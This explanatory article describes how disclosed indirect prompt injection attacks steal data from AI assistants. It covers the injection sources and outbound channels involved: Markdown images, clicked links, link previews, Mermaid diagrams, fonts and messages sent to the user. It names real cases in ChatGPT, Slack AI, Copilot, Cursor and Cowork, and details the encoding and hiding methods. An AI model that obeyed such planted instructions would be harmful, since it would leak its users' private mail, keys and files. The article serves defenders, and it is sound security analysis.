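# How data leaves AI assistants in disclosed prompt injection attacks: outbound channels and injection sources

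## What are the parts of an attack that makes an AI assistant leak data?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Microsoft 365 Copilot consists of a large language model and the ordinary software around it. The model takes in text and produces text. The software searches the user's mailbox, opens web pages, passes what it finds to the model and displays the answer. When the model outputs a request for the software to take an action, such as searching the mailbox or opening a page, developers call that request a tool call.

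In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the assistant will read, such as an email or a web page, and the assistant follows them. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's account. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced the idea and showed it working against Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. Earlier work on hostile prompts had assumed that the person typing was the attacker. The paper listed theft of private data as one of several harms, and researchers have since demonstrated it against many products.

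### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the software combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the page into one text, then splits it into tokens, or word fragments. The model writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. Labels in the text can mark where each part came from, and developers can train the model to give some parts more weight. But the labels are also tokens, and the model has no mechanism that prevents a sentence in the web page from affecting the output as an instruction from the user would.

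The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input such as a website's search box. Both attacks pass off data as instructions. Programmers can stop SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never executes the input. However, David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no such separation. In his example, a recruiter uses a tool to score CVs, and a candidate adds a hidden line ordering the tool to approve the application, which it may well do.

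Developers can still make injections less likely to succeed by training models to rank the user's instructions above anything in retrieved text, marking off untrusted passages, and scanning for suspicious wording. David C doubts that these measures will ever eliminate the problem, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns against expecting to solve it permanently.

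OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks the company knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but it gives no rate, so the current odds of success are hard to estimate. The article reproduces one attack email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025. The email reads like a dull memo about a restructuring and claims that the recipient's assistant has full authorization to look up an employee's details and submit them. It worked in 50% of tests, though the user's request in those tests helped the attacker by telling ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source on a new employee process. Even so, a 50% success rate is enough for an attacker who can send a second email.

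### From the inbox to the attacker's server

An exploit chain is the full sequence of steps by which an attacker's planted text sends private data to the attacker. It needs an injection source, where the attacker's text enters. It also needs access to private data, which the user has usually given the assistant on purpose, and an outbound channel, the feature that carries the data to a place the attacker can read.

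In an invented example, Nadia buys timber for a furniture maker, and her office assistant can search her mailbox. A stranger sends her an email that looks like a price list, and she never opens it. One paragraph, in white type on a white background, contains instructions for any AI assistant that processes the message. The assistant is to give the lowest price that a competing supplier has quoted and include a picture whose web address ends in that figure.

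On Tuesday she asks the assistant what her suppliers have sent this week. The software searches the mailbox and gives the model a dozen messages, including the stranger's. The stranger's message is the injection source, because it carries the instructions to the model. The model follows the white paragraph and makes a tool call to search for quotations. The software runs the search, since Nadia installed it to search her mail, and finds a rival's offer of 48,200 euros. The model writes its summary and adds a picture to be loaded from the stranger's website, with 48200 at the end of the address. Nadia's chat window requests the picture to display it, and that request is the outbound channel. She sees a decent summary and perhaps a small broken image. The stranger reads the number in the website's log.

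Security researchers call this kind of attack zero-click because the victim does not have to click anything the attacker supplied. Nadia only had to use her assistant as she normally would, and the stranger could wait until she did.

Nadia's case has a close counterpart in a real product. On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs, a security research team, published three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes how a malicious email waits unopened in the inbox until the user makes a legitimate request and Copilot retrieves it. The data then leaves through the address of an image, a link to a saved file, or code, despite a documented block on outbound traffic from the sandbox, the sealed-off environment where such code is supposed to run. All three attacks start from an email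 and draw on the same store of work mail, chats and files, but each sends the data out through a different channel.

Injections can come from many sources besides email. Greshake and colleagues distinguish text that an attacker plants where a search engine or coding assistant may retrieve it from text that the attacker sends to the target. They also describe users who copy a passage from a malicious website and paste it into the chat themselves. A short injection can direct the model to fetch longer instructions from elsewhere, and the injected text can be placed in an image if the model can read images.

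OpenAI describes the same parts with two older security terms, source and sink. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. "Sink" is broader than "outbound channel" because it includes tools that leak no data, such as one that deletes files.

### How a web address carries data

Requesting a web address sends information to whoever runs the site. The address begins with the site's name, followed by a path and often a query, which is a string of named values after a question mark. When someone searches a shop's website for a blue kettle, the words "blue" and "kettle" usually appear in the address bar because the browser sent them to the shop as part of the request for the page.

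A site's owner decides how to use the part of an address after the site's name, and may ignore it. The server will commonly log the full address anyway, along with the time of the request, because site owners use these logs to count visitors and trace faults. An attacker who controls a site therefore needs no special software to receive stolen data. As OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, the attacker only has to get the model to request an address containing the private value, then look in the log. The picture or page at that address need not exist, since a server can log failed requests too. Encryption doesn't prevent the leak, because it hides the address's path and query from eavesdroppers but not from the attacker's server, which is the intended recipient.

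Common server software accepts web addresses of up to a few thousand characters, which is enough for a password, a price or several email subject lines, but far too little for a mailbox. An attacker can split longer text across several requests. Spaces and some other characters must be encoded in an address, which a language model can easily do.

Software routinely requests web addresses without anybody clicking, for example to load embedded images or preview pages. OpenAI notes that private data can leave this way even if the visible answer contains nothing sensitive.

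Three terms come up in nearly every account of these attacks and their repair:

- **Markdown** is a plain-text notation for formatting, links and images that chat applications turn into a displayed page. Asterisks around a word put it in italics, and a short pattern of brackets with an address inside becomes a link or, with an exclamation mark in front, an image. A model that can only write text can therefore cause the chat window to request an address. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, calls theft by this route Markdown exfiltration.
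- **An allowlist** is a list of the only sites or addresses that a program may contact. The difference between sites and addresses matters: if the list approves a whole site, the attacker may still choose everything that comes after the site's name. OpenAI gives a further reason for caution, which is that many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at an approved site and finish at the attacker's.
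- **A Content Security Policy (CSP)** is a set of rules that a website gives the browser about which sites it may load images, scripts and other content from. It works as an allowlist that the browser enforces. If the model writes an image from a site outside the rules, the browser declines to request it. A request that the assistant's own servers make does not pass through the user's browser, and the policy has no hold over it.

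### The lethal trifecta

On 16 June 2025, Willison wrote that an assistant is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He called this combination the lethal trifecta. In an exploit chain, untrusted content supplies the injection source and external communication supplies the outbound channel.

Willison argues that removing any one of the three parts stops the theft. If the assistant never reads a stranger's text, the stranger cannot instruct it. If it has no private data, there is nothing worth stealing, and if it cannot send data out, the attacker cannot collect any. Because this approach limits what the system can do, it works no matter how often the model follows an attacker's instructions, which makes it more appealing than filters. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that advertise a 95% detection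 rate, because an attacker can keep rephrasing the instructions and only needs to succeed once.

All three conditions are necessary for the theft, but they do not guarantee it. The model must also follow the planted text, and OpenAI's account suggests that ChatGPT now usually refuses. Removing a condition prevents the theft only if the condition is really gone, which can be hard to check. A tool for reading web pages also sends messages out, because it makes a request for each page. Even a link that the user might click counts as external communication under Willison's definition. A mailbox supplies both private data and untrusted content, so an assistant that can also send mail meets all three conditions with one tool.

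Willison gives a similar case from GitHub, the code-hosting site. GitHub's official connector for AI assistants used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging tools into models. The connector let an assistant read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and publish proposed changes where an attacker could see them. Users who combine tools from different makers can also assemble the trifecta, even if no single maker supplied all three parts. Vendors have mostly chosen to close the outbound channel, which Willison also considers generally the easiest condition to remove.

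The trifecta covers only confidentiality, so an assistant that lacks one of the three conditions can still harm its user. In David C's example, the recruiter gets a false score from the assistant, but the CV steals no data. Greshake and colleagues describe assistants that give wrong summaries, hide particular sources or insert advertisements, and others that an attacker makes unusable. Planted text can also tell an assistant to delete files. These attacks need untrusted content and either a user who believes the answer or a tool that can do damage, so blocking every outbound request would not prevent them.

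### What a disclosure is evidence of

Nearly everything the public knows about these exploit chains comes from disclosures. A researcher finds a flaw, builds a demonstration, typically with test accounts and invented secrets, and reports it privately to the vendor. The researcher publishes after the vendor repairs the flaw or declines to. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Microsoft closed ReLeak's three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026, and the public learned of them 18 days after the last repair.

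Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a zero-click leak in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023, according to his Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI had no bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws), and he found little interest there in fixing the problem. He reported the same flaw in Bing Chat to Microsoft, which applied a Content Security Policy in May 2023.

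A disclosed exploit shows that the attack chain worked on a real product at a certain date, and a vendor's patch is good confirmation. The exploit seldom shows that anyone lost data. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Cato knows of no customers affected by ReLeak. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a researcher outside Microsoft is poorly placed to know.

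There is less evidence of real attacks. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, for text that looked like instructions to an AI. Its Gemini model sorted the hits, and people checked the results. Most were pranks, attempts to promote a business, notes to guide AI summaries, or efforts to keep AI systems away. Only a small number aimed to steal data, and these were crude; Google's example was a site owner's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025, but detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reports planted instructions on live websites.

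An instruction on a live page proves that somebody attempted an attack, but it is little evidence of whether any assistant obeyed. Google's search could also have missed many attempts, because it started from known phrases and used Common Crawl, which leaves out most social media. Common Crawl also doesn't include private inboxes, where a ReLeak email would have arrived.

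## How can displaying an image send private data to an attacker?

Nadia's assistant leaked a supplier's price because its answer included an image from an attacker's website. Nobody broke into her browser or mailbox. The model followed the attacker's instructions, and every other program involved worked as designed.

### From text to request

A language model has no network connection. In Nadia's case, it only writes the Markdown for an image. The image's address comes from the planted text, except for the 48200 at the end. At this point the address is only text in a draft answer, and the stranger has received nothing.

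The assistant's software passes the answer to the client, the web page or app where Nadia reads it. A program in the client, called a renderer, turns the answer's Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages. Here it produces an image element, which gives the browser the address of a picture to display.

The browser then requests the image from the attacker's server. Under the HTML standard (WHATWG, 2025), browsers load images immediately by default, but they may offer to load them on demand, which the standard suggests for people with limited bandwidth. A web page can also delay the request until the reader scrolls near the image. Browsers sometimes reuse an image already loaded from the same address, but a newly stolen value creates a new address, so the browser has to send a new request.

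The attacker's server logs the request, which contains the private data, and sends back an image. That image can be an ordinary one, so scanning it for malware would find nothing.

*A New Era in LLM Security* (2024) makes the same distinction in ChatGPT between the model, which outputs the image link, and the interface, which fetches the image before displaying it. A fix in Microsoft's Azure AI Playground, a site for trying out models, shows how much depends on the interface. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* reports that the leak stopped when Microsoft apparently began inserting a space into the Markdown. The model could still write the stolen data into an address, but the interface no longer recognised the result as an image.

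The security company PromptArmor describes an attack in which a second model checks the answer, flags the image as malicious and blocks the answer before it reaches the user. No request goes out at that point. A developer later opens the flagged conversation in OpenAI's developer platform to see what went wrong. Because the platform displays Markdown, it loads the image, which sends the user's data to the attacker.

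### Why the channel suits an attacker

A chatbot that cannot browse, send mail or run code can still communicate externally if its chat window loads remote images, because displaying an image needs no tool. A developer might reasonably overlook this. Giving that chatbot a folder of private documents and a stranger's file to summarise completes Willison's trifecta.

The user doesn't have to approve loading the image either. Many assistants ask before they use a tool that contacts an outside site, but *Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on coding agents, points out that a renderer loads images without asking. The user also doesn't have to see anything, because the image can be a single transparent pixel. If the attacker's server returns a real image of that size, there isn't even a broken-image icon, which might have puzzled Nadia.

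The feature is also common, because people like answers with pictures. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to show images on ChatGPT plugins*, quotes developer documentation that said the model could output an image address and ChatGPT would display the image. *Trust No AI* (2024), a paper by Johann Rehberger, lists eleven products in which he found the flaw and adds that mobile and desktop apps often have it too.

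An attacker can also delay the theft. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes a demonstration in which text on a web page took control of Microsoft's chatbot at once, but the image appeared only a couple of exchanges later. A user who noticed something odd at that point would have had little reason to connect it with the page.

The attack partly fails if the model copies the attacker's image but doesn't attach the user's data. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) tested AIRA, an agent that writes research reports, by planting an image URL with blanks for the user's details. The scoring gave half marks if the image appeared in the report with the blanks unfilled. AIRA's report included the image with a test user's email address filled in.

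### How much fits in an address

Base64, specified in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), is a common way to encode text for a web address. It splits each three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits and writes each group as one of 64 characters. A variant for web addresses replaces the plus sign and the slash, which can cause problems there.

Base64 encodes every three bytes as four characters. A 1,500-byte text has 500 groups of three bytes, so it takes up 500 × 4 = 2,000 characters of the address. If the length is not a multiple of three, standard base64 pads the last group to four characters.

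The table below applies this to data an attacker might want, assuming plain English text at one byte per character and six characters per word, including the space.

| Data | Size in bytes | Length in base64 | Requests at 2,000 characters each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six-digit one-time code | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| 16-character password | 16 | 24 | 1 |
| 250-word email | 1,500 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Ten such emails | 15,000 | 20,000 | 10 |
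| Mailbox of 10,000 such emails | 15,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 10,000 |

Percent-encoding, the other usual method, leaves ordinary letters unchanged and replaces each space with three characters. The 250-word email comes to about the same length as in base64, since 1,250 letters at one character each and 250 spaces at three make 2,000 characters. Base64 produces much shorter output for Chinese, where a typical character occupies three bytes and takes four characters in base64 but nine in percent-encoding.

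Most software accepts addresses much longer than 2,000 characters. Chromium's *Guidelines for URL Display* puts the limit in Google's Chrome browser at 2 MB. For servers, http.dev's *414 URI Too Long* gives common defaults of 4 to 8 KB and notes a recommendation that software support addresses of at least 8,000 bytes. At that length, a single request could carry almost 6,000 bytes of data, or nearly four of the emails in the table. The receiving server belongs to the attacker, who can raise its limit.

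The model is the tighter constraint because it has to write out the whole address itself, and a long one takes time to produce while the user waits. The model can also make mistakes. A wrong character in a base64 string spoils a byte or two, but a missing one scrambles everything after it unless the attacker works out where the gap is.

Researchers' demonstrations have usually taken much less data than an image address can hold. The planted text in the Bing Chat demonstration called for a 200-character summary of the page and the conversation, plus any passwords on the page. In base64, the summary alone comes to 268 characters. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* describes a July 2023 attack on Anthropic's assistant that used instructions hidden in an uploaded file about Albert Einstein to take a 20-word summary of the user's earlier messages. Because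 the model can search and summarise, it can pick out the few hundred characters worth stealing, so the attacker has less need to copy a whole mailbox.

An attacker who wants the whole conversation may be able to store it elsewhere first, then use the image to send only a short link to it. Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* did this with plugins, which were add-ons that connected ChatGPT to outside services. The planted text made a plugin turn the conversation into a document, a diagram or a video with subtitles, which the plugin's service stored online. The attacker could not have guessed the copy's address, so the image's URL included it. This version does need a tool, and it worked because some plugins ran without asking the user.

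### Samoilenko's demonstration against ChatGPT

Roman Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* is an early public demonstration of the image channel, tested on the version of ChatGPT released on 14 March 2023. The paper has no date, but Willison (2023) linked to it on 14 April.

ChatGPT could not yet read web pages for most users, so Samoilenko got his instructions into the chat through the clipboard. When a visitor copies a passage from the attacker's website, a script on the page adds instructions to the copied text. The visitor then pastes the text into ChatGPT, perhaps to ask a question about it, and sends the attacker's instructions too. The instructions are visible in the pasted text, but Samoilenko observed that very few people look carefully at what they paste.

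The instructions told ChatGPT to add a transparent single-pixel image to its answer and put data from the chat in the image's address. In one test, ChatGPT had just corrected a short piece of code, and the corrected code arrived at Samoilenko's server. In another, the instructions applied to all later answers, so when he asked about the world's tallest building and the first US president, each question reached the server as ChatGPT answered it. He also built a website where people could try the attack on their own chats and watch the data come in.

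The attack was unreliable because ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts. Samoilenko found that success also depended on the topic of the conversation, the wording of the user's next message and the position of the instructions in the pasted text. Earlier questions and code were easy to extract, but passwords and API keys (secret codes that programs use to log in to online services) were very difficult. However, his own test extracted code that contained a login name and password, so the difficulty of extracting passwords directly did little to protect those embedded in other content.

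Rehberger writes in *ChatGPT Plugins* that Samoilenko discovered the flaw at the end of March 2023 and that he himself found it independently a few days later. When he reported it, OpenAI told him that displaying images was a feature, but it began to restrict them that December.

Before Samoilenko's attack, researchers had shown data leaving an assistant through other channels. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant with tools for searching and for fetching web addresses, and pointed out that these requests could carry information to an attacker. They also made Bing Chat coax a user into giving a name and then offer a link containing it, an attack that required the victim to type the name and click the link. Willison (2023) noted this attack on 1 March in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*. Samoilenko's attack appears to be the first public demonstration in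 which the chat window sent the data by loading an image.

### Whose computer requests the image

In the simplest design, the user's own browser or app fetches the image. Along with the data in the image's URL, the attacker's server receives the user's IP address, which gives a rough location and may identify an employer's network. It also receives the user agent, a line of text naming the browser and operating system, and sometimes the page that the request came from. The time of the request shows when the user was reading the answer.

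An image request can reveal useful information even if the address contains nothing from the chat. *ChatGPhish*, published in May 2026 by the identity security company Permiso, planted instructions in web pages and had ChatGPT summarise them. The answers included images from addresses the researchers had fixed in advance. Permiso says its server recorded an IP address, a user agent and precise timing whenever an answer appeared, enough to confirm that a particular target had read a particular page through ChatGPT. OpenAI marked the report as a duplicate of an earlier one.

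Permiso leaves open whether ChatGPT's own systems or the user's browser sent the request, and its conclusion about identifying targets depends partly on which one did. Some services fetch remote images on their own servers and pass copies to the user, so the attacker sees the IP address and user agent of the vendor's server and learns nothing about the user's location or device. But an attacker who gives each target a different image address can still tell whose assistant displayed the image.

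Rehberger's server logs from September 2023 seem to contain both kinds of request. Two entries from his tests of the plugin technique on 16 September list Firefox on a Mac, which is consistent with his own browser loading the image. A third, from the same afternoon, has the user agent ChatGPT-User and a link to OpenAI's page about its bots. That suggests the request came from OpenAI's side, though any program can use any user agent, and his post doesn't discuss the difference between the entries.

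Fetching the image through the vendor's server hides the user's IP address, but the server still sends the stolen data because it has to request the same URL to get the image. In Rehberger's log, the URL in the ChatGPT-User entry contained the text of his test conversation, including a greeting from an invented user called Alice who liked finance and cookies.

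## How do links, link previews and diagrams carry data out?

An assistant that never loads remote images can still write links in its answers, and a planted instruction can make it put private data in a link's address. The data leaves only when something requests that address, often because the user clicks the link. In several products, however, a messaging service's link preview or a diagram has triggered the request without a click.

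### Links that the user clicks

Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, has public channels, which everyone in the workspace can read, and private channels, which only members can read. Slack AI answers questions by searching the messages the user can see, including those in public channels the user has never joined. Any colleague can therefore post text that Slack AI may read when it answers someone else's question.

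PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published on 20 August 2024, describes a theft between two test accounts. The victim stored an API key in a private channel with no other members, as people do when they use Slack as a notebook. The attacker created a public channel, also with no other members, and posted a single message instructing Slack AI to answer questions about that key with an error message and a link for logging in again. The link's address pointed to the attacker's site and ended in a placeholder word for the model to replace with the key.

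When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the search found both the private note and the attacker's message, and the software passed them to the model. The model wrote the fake error and put the real key in the link. Once the victim clicked the link, the key appeared in the server log of the attacker, who had never had access to the private channel.

The victim would have struggled to work out what had happened. Slack AI is supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer, but it cited only the victim's own note. The attacker's message wasn't on the first page of search results either. In a second demonstration, a user asked for a manager's recent messages, and a planted message made Slack AI reply with a phishing link. That answer did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that Slack AI's citations were partly random.

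PromptArmor had reported the flaw on 14 August. After some questions, Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. Slack wrote that the information in PromptArmor's first video came from a public channel, which any member of the workspace can search, as intended. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2024) took this to mean that Slack did not yet understand the problem. The reply explained why members can read public messages, which nobody disputed, but it did not address how a public message had changed what the assistant did with a private one.

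PromptArmor published the next day, and Slack patched the flaw within hours. Slack (2024) dates the patch to 20 August, but SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* dates it to the 21st, the day of the announcement. Slack didn't explain in its statement what the patch changed. It said that "under very limited and specific circumstances" someone with an account in the same workspace could phish users for certain data, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

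Slack was right that the demonstrated attack needed an account in the workspace, and it also needed a click. But the word "phish" understates how serious the attack was. In ordinary phishing, the victim has to type a password into a fake page and may notice something wrong before finishing. In this attack, clicking the link was enough to leak the key, and the link came from the company's own assistant in reply to a question the victim had just asked.

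Requiring an account was also becoming a weaker safeguard. On the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files and connected drives, so an outsider could hide instructions in a PDF and wait for an employee to upload it. PromptArmor had already finished testing and didn't try this attack, but thought it highly likely to work. SC Media asked Salesforce about it and got no answer.

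ASCII smuggling encodes stolen data in characters that the screen doesn't show, so even a user who hovers over a link can't see the data in its address. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also disclosed in August 2024, that started from a malicious email or shared document. The planted text made Copilot fetch other emails without asking the user, then write a link with their contents hidden in it. The attacker could make the instructions take effect only for a particular user.

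Blocking remote images doesn't stop links like these. Willison notes that after a 2025 leak in Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent product, the company corrected its rules on images and also stopped the agent from writing links to untrusted sites.

### Link previews that need no click

When someone pastes a link into a messaging application, the application often fetches the page to show a card with its title, a description and perhaps a picture. This feature, called link preview or unfurling, is much older than AI agents and is useful when a person has chosen the link. But if a model has followed an attacker's instructions to write a link containing private data, the fetch sends that data to the attacker.

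An agent on such a service posts its answer as a message. The service finds the link in the message and requests its address, including any data the model put at the end. The attacker's server logs the request and returns a page, which the service uses to make the preview card. The attacker has the data before the user sees the card, so deleting the message won't prevent the leak.

In August 2024, Rehberger described how Slack's link previews could leak chatbot conversations, in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. Outside developers can connect programs to Slack, including chatbots, and according to Slack's documentation, it expanded links in these programs' messages into previews by default. Rehberger had a program post a link to his own website, and his server log soon showed a visit from Slack's link-expanding software. In the attack he described, a chatbot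 reads a web page with hidden instructions to write a link containing an earlier message from the conversation, and Slack fetches the link.

His test is good evidence about Slack's default, but it doesn't show how many chatbots were exposed. That depended on how many developers had left previews on, and he didn't name any product that leaked data this way.

The request comes from Slack rather than the user's browser, so a Content Security Policy can't block it. The same is true of images that a vendor's server fetches.

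By early 2026, more people were using messaging apps to instruct agents that could read their files and accounts. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, from February 2026, reports that OpenClaw, a popular self-hosted agent, was vulnerable by default when used through Telegram. An attacker's text could make OpenClaw reply with a link containing private data, and the link preview request would send that data out immediately. A log from the tests shows a name and an API key arriving. The data stopped arriving after the testers turned off previews in OpenClaw's configuration file, which is strong evidence that the preview was responsible.

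PromptArmor also ran a public website where people could test other combinations of agent and messaging application. The site recorded each preview request, the software that made it and the data it carried. Visitors could identify the agent behind a request, or report a combination that had produced none. PromptArmor believes many other agents have the same problem. The public test can't show how common it is, though, because the results depended on who took part, how they had set up their agents and whether they described the setup correctly. PromptArmor singles out OpenClaw on Telegram, the only combination for which it reports a comparison with previews on and off.

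To reduce this risk, PromptArmor recommends that messaging services let developers control link previews, and that developers use those controls or pass the choice on to users. It also suggests settings for individual chats and channels, so that a team could keep previews on in chats between colleagues and turn them off where an agent posts.

In both documented cases, previews could already be turned off. Slack let developers do this for each message their program posted, and OpenClaw had a setting for Telegram. The agent's developer could therefore fix the problem fastest, but OpenClaw left previews on unless the user changed a configuration file. A messaging service could protect far more people at once by turning previews off by default for messages from bots, although harmless bots would lose their previews too.

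A developer can turn off link previews only in messages that the agent posts. If a user copies the answer into another messaging application, that application may fetch the link. Even with previews off everywhere, the link still contains the data, but the attacker needs a user to click it, as in the Slack AI attack.

### Diagrams as a second display path

Mermaid is a tool that turns short text descriptions into diagrams. For example, two names with an arrow between them become two labelled boxes joined by an arrow. Several AI products have built Mermaid into their displays, which lets a model that produces only text give the user a flowchart.

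Depending on how a product sets up Mermaid, a box in a diagram can include an image from another website or link to a page, and the diagram's text can set colours and other styles. Mermaid draws the diagram separately from the rest of the answer, so a developer who has stopped the chat window from loading Markdown images may forget that Mermaid can load images too. Code that checks an answer for Markdown images will also miss an image in a diagram, because it is written in different notation.

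Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, had this flaw in 2025. Rehberger found that its Mermaid diagrams could load images from outside servers without asking for confirmation. In the attack described in Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*, he hid instructions in a comment at the top of a small program, then asked Cursor to explain the file. Cursor collected the notes it had stored about him from earlier sessions and drew a diagram with an image whose address contained them. When the diagram appeared, Cursor loaded the image, which sent the notes to his server.

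In another test, the instructions made Cursor search a project for API keys, which are more valuable to an attacker, and send them out the same way.

Rehberger noticed that the diagram in Cursor hid the stolen data better than the usual image attack does. Chat windows typically show an answer as the model writes it, so a user may see a long, strange address before the image loads. Cursor showed only the finished diagram, so the user had no chance to see the data going into it.

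Rehberger reported the flaw on 30 June 2025, and Cursor's developers fixed it a week later for version 1.3, which was available from 29 July. MITRE's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025), the entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, gives it a medium severity score of 4.4 out of 10. That looks low for a flaw that can leak API keys without a click. The entry rates the effect on confidentiality as high but lists a high level of privileges as a requirement for the attacker. This requirement is hard to reconcile with Rehberger's demonstration, where the attacker only had to get a file in front of a developer.

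CVELogic's *CVE-2025-61589* describes a second flaw of the same kind in versions up to 1.6, including ways to bypass the first fix. The flaw's catalogue entry appeared on 3 October 2025, and according to SentinelOne, version 1.7 fixed the flaw.

Later that month, the security researcher Adam Logue published a Mermaid attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used a link instead of an image. BeyondMachines' *Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability enables data theft through malicious Mermaid diagrams* (2025) describes the steps. The victim receives an Excel workbook and asks Copilot to summarise it. The first sheet contains plausible financial figures and white text that instructs Copilot to read the second sheet before summarising anything. White text on the second sheet instructs Copilot that, instead of summarising the workbook, it should tell the user that the document is sensitive and requires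 a login.

Copilot searches for the user's recent work emails and converts them to hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two characters. It then draws a Mermaid diagram of a single box, styled as a login button with a padlock. The box links to the attacker's server, and the link's address contains the encoded emails. Mermaid limits the length of each line in a diagram, so the planted text also tells Copilot to break the encoded emails into short pieces.

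Hexadecimal is less efficient than base64. A 1,500-byte email takes up 2,000 characters in base64 but 3,000 in hexadecimal, so an 8,000-character address holds fewer than three such emails in hexadecimal.

When the user clicked the button, the emails were sent to the attacker's server. Copilot then replaced the diagram with a small frame showing the server's response. Logue made his server return a picture of Microsoft's real login screen, which was roughly what the user expected to see. After a few seconds the frame disappeared from the chat, which removed the most obvious sign of the attack.

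Logue's attack needed the user to trust a login button and click it, whereas Cursor's users only had to ask about a file. The click was a weak obstacle, because office workers often log in to Microsoft services and this request appeared inside a Microsoft product just after they had tried to open a document.

Microsoft responded by making the diagrams non-interactive, according to daily.dev, so a box could no longer work as a link. Logue received no bounty because the programme didn't cover Microsoft 365 Copilot at the time. BeyondMachines doubted that the patch covered every variant, though it didn't identify one that still worked.

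By then Rehberger had already reported that data could leave the same product through another display feature. Copilot could preview a small web page inside the chat, and Microsoft had set the preview to remove image elements. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how he asked Copilot to write a page with every method it could generate for loading something from an outside server. One method worked because the page's style sheet could still request a background image.

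The Content Security Policy still restricted images to a list of approved sites, which varied between Word, Excel and the other places where Copilot runs. Rehberger then found that the rules for fonts were looser. A page could load a font from his own server, and the browser would request it from an address containing the user's data.

The preview was closed by default, so the user should have had to open it. Rehberger added a sentence to the planted text asking Copilot to show the preview, and Copilot reliably did. In his demonstration, a user opened a shared Word document and typed only "hi there" to Copilot. Copilot then searched the mailbox for a particular email, opened a preview and sent the email's contents out in the font's address. Rehberger reported the problem on 16 October 2025 and received a bounty that December. Microsoft finished fixing it on 5 March 2026.

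Rehberger warns that an assistant sold for use on other people's websites may be safe on one site and leak data on another if it relies on the surrounding page's security policy to stop leaks. He argues that the assistant's maker and the site's owner need to agree on who is responsible for blocking leaks.

### Messages that load images in another application

An agent that can send messages may leak data even if its own window displays nothing dangerous, because another program will display the messages. This happened with Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft 365 agent that can read a user's work files and act on the user's behalf. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) explains that the agent runs in a sandbox on remote servers, mostly uses Anthropic's Claude models, and was then available through a preview programme.

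According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork would ask permission before taking sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat application. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that Cowork sent messages without asking when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this. Although such a message went only to the user, it could contain images from outside websites, which Teams or Outlook would request when the user opened it.

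In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user uploads a skill, a file of instructions the agent follows for a recurring job. People often find such files online. The attacker wrote five of the 81 lines in this one. When the user asks for a review of the week's work, Cowork follows the skill and prepares a summary to send to the user in Teams. In the five lines, the attacker claims that an outside service can add document previews to the summary, so Cowork puts images in the message, and each image's address contains a link to one of the user's files.

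These pre-authenticated download links let anyone who has them download the file without logging in. They get around the limit on how much data fits in an address, because a link of ordinary length can give the attacker an entire spreadsheet. Teams requests the images when the user opens it, and the attacker then finds the links in the server's log and downloads the files. The user could have checked Cowork's record of the task before opening Teams, but it showed only that Cowork had sent a message, not the message's contents.

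PromptArmor used a Teams message in this demonstration and says that email opened in Outlook carries the same risk. On 26 May, Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, described the attack as using emails to the user's own inbox. In either version, the user has to open a message. Getting a user to do that is much easier than getting them to click a suspicious link, because the message comes from their own assistant and contains the summary they asked for.

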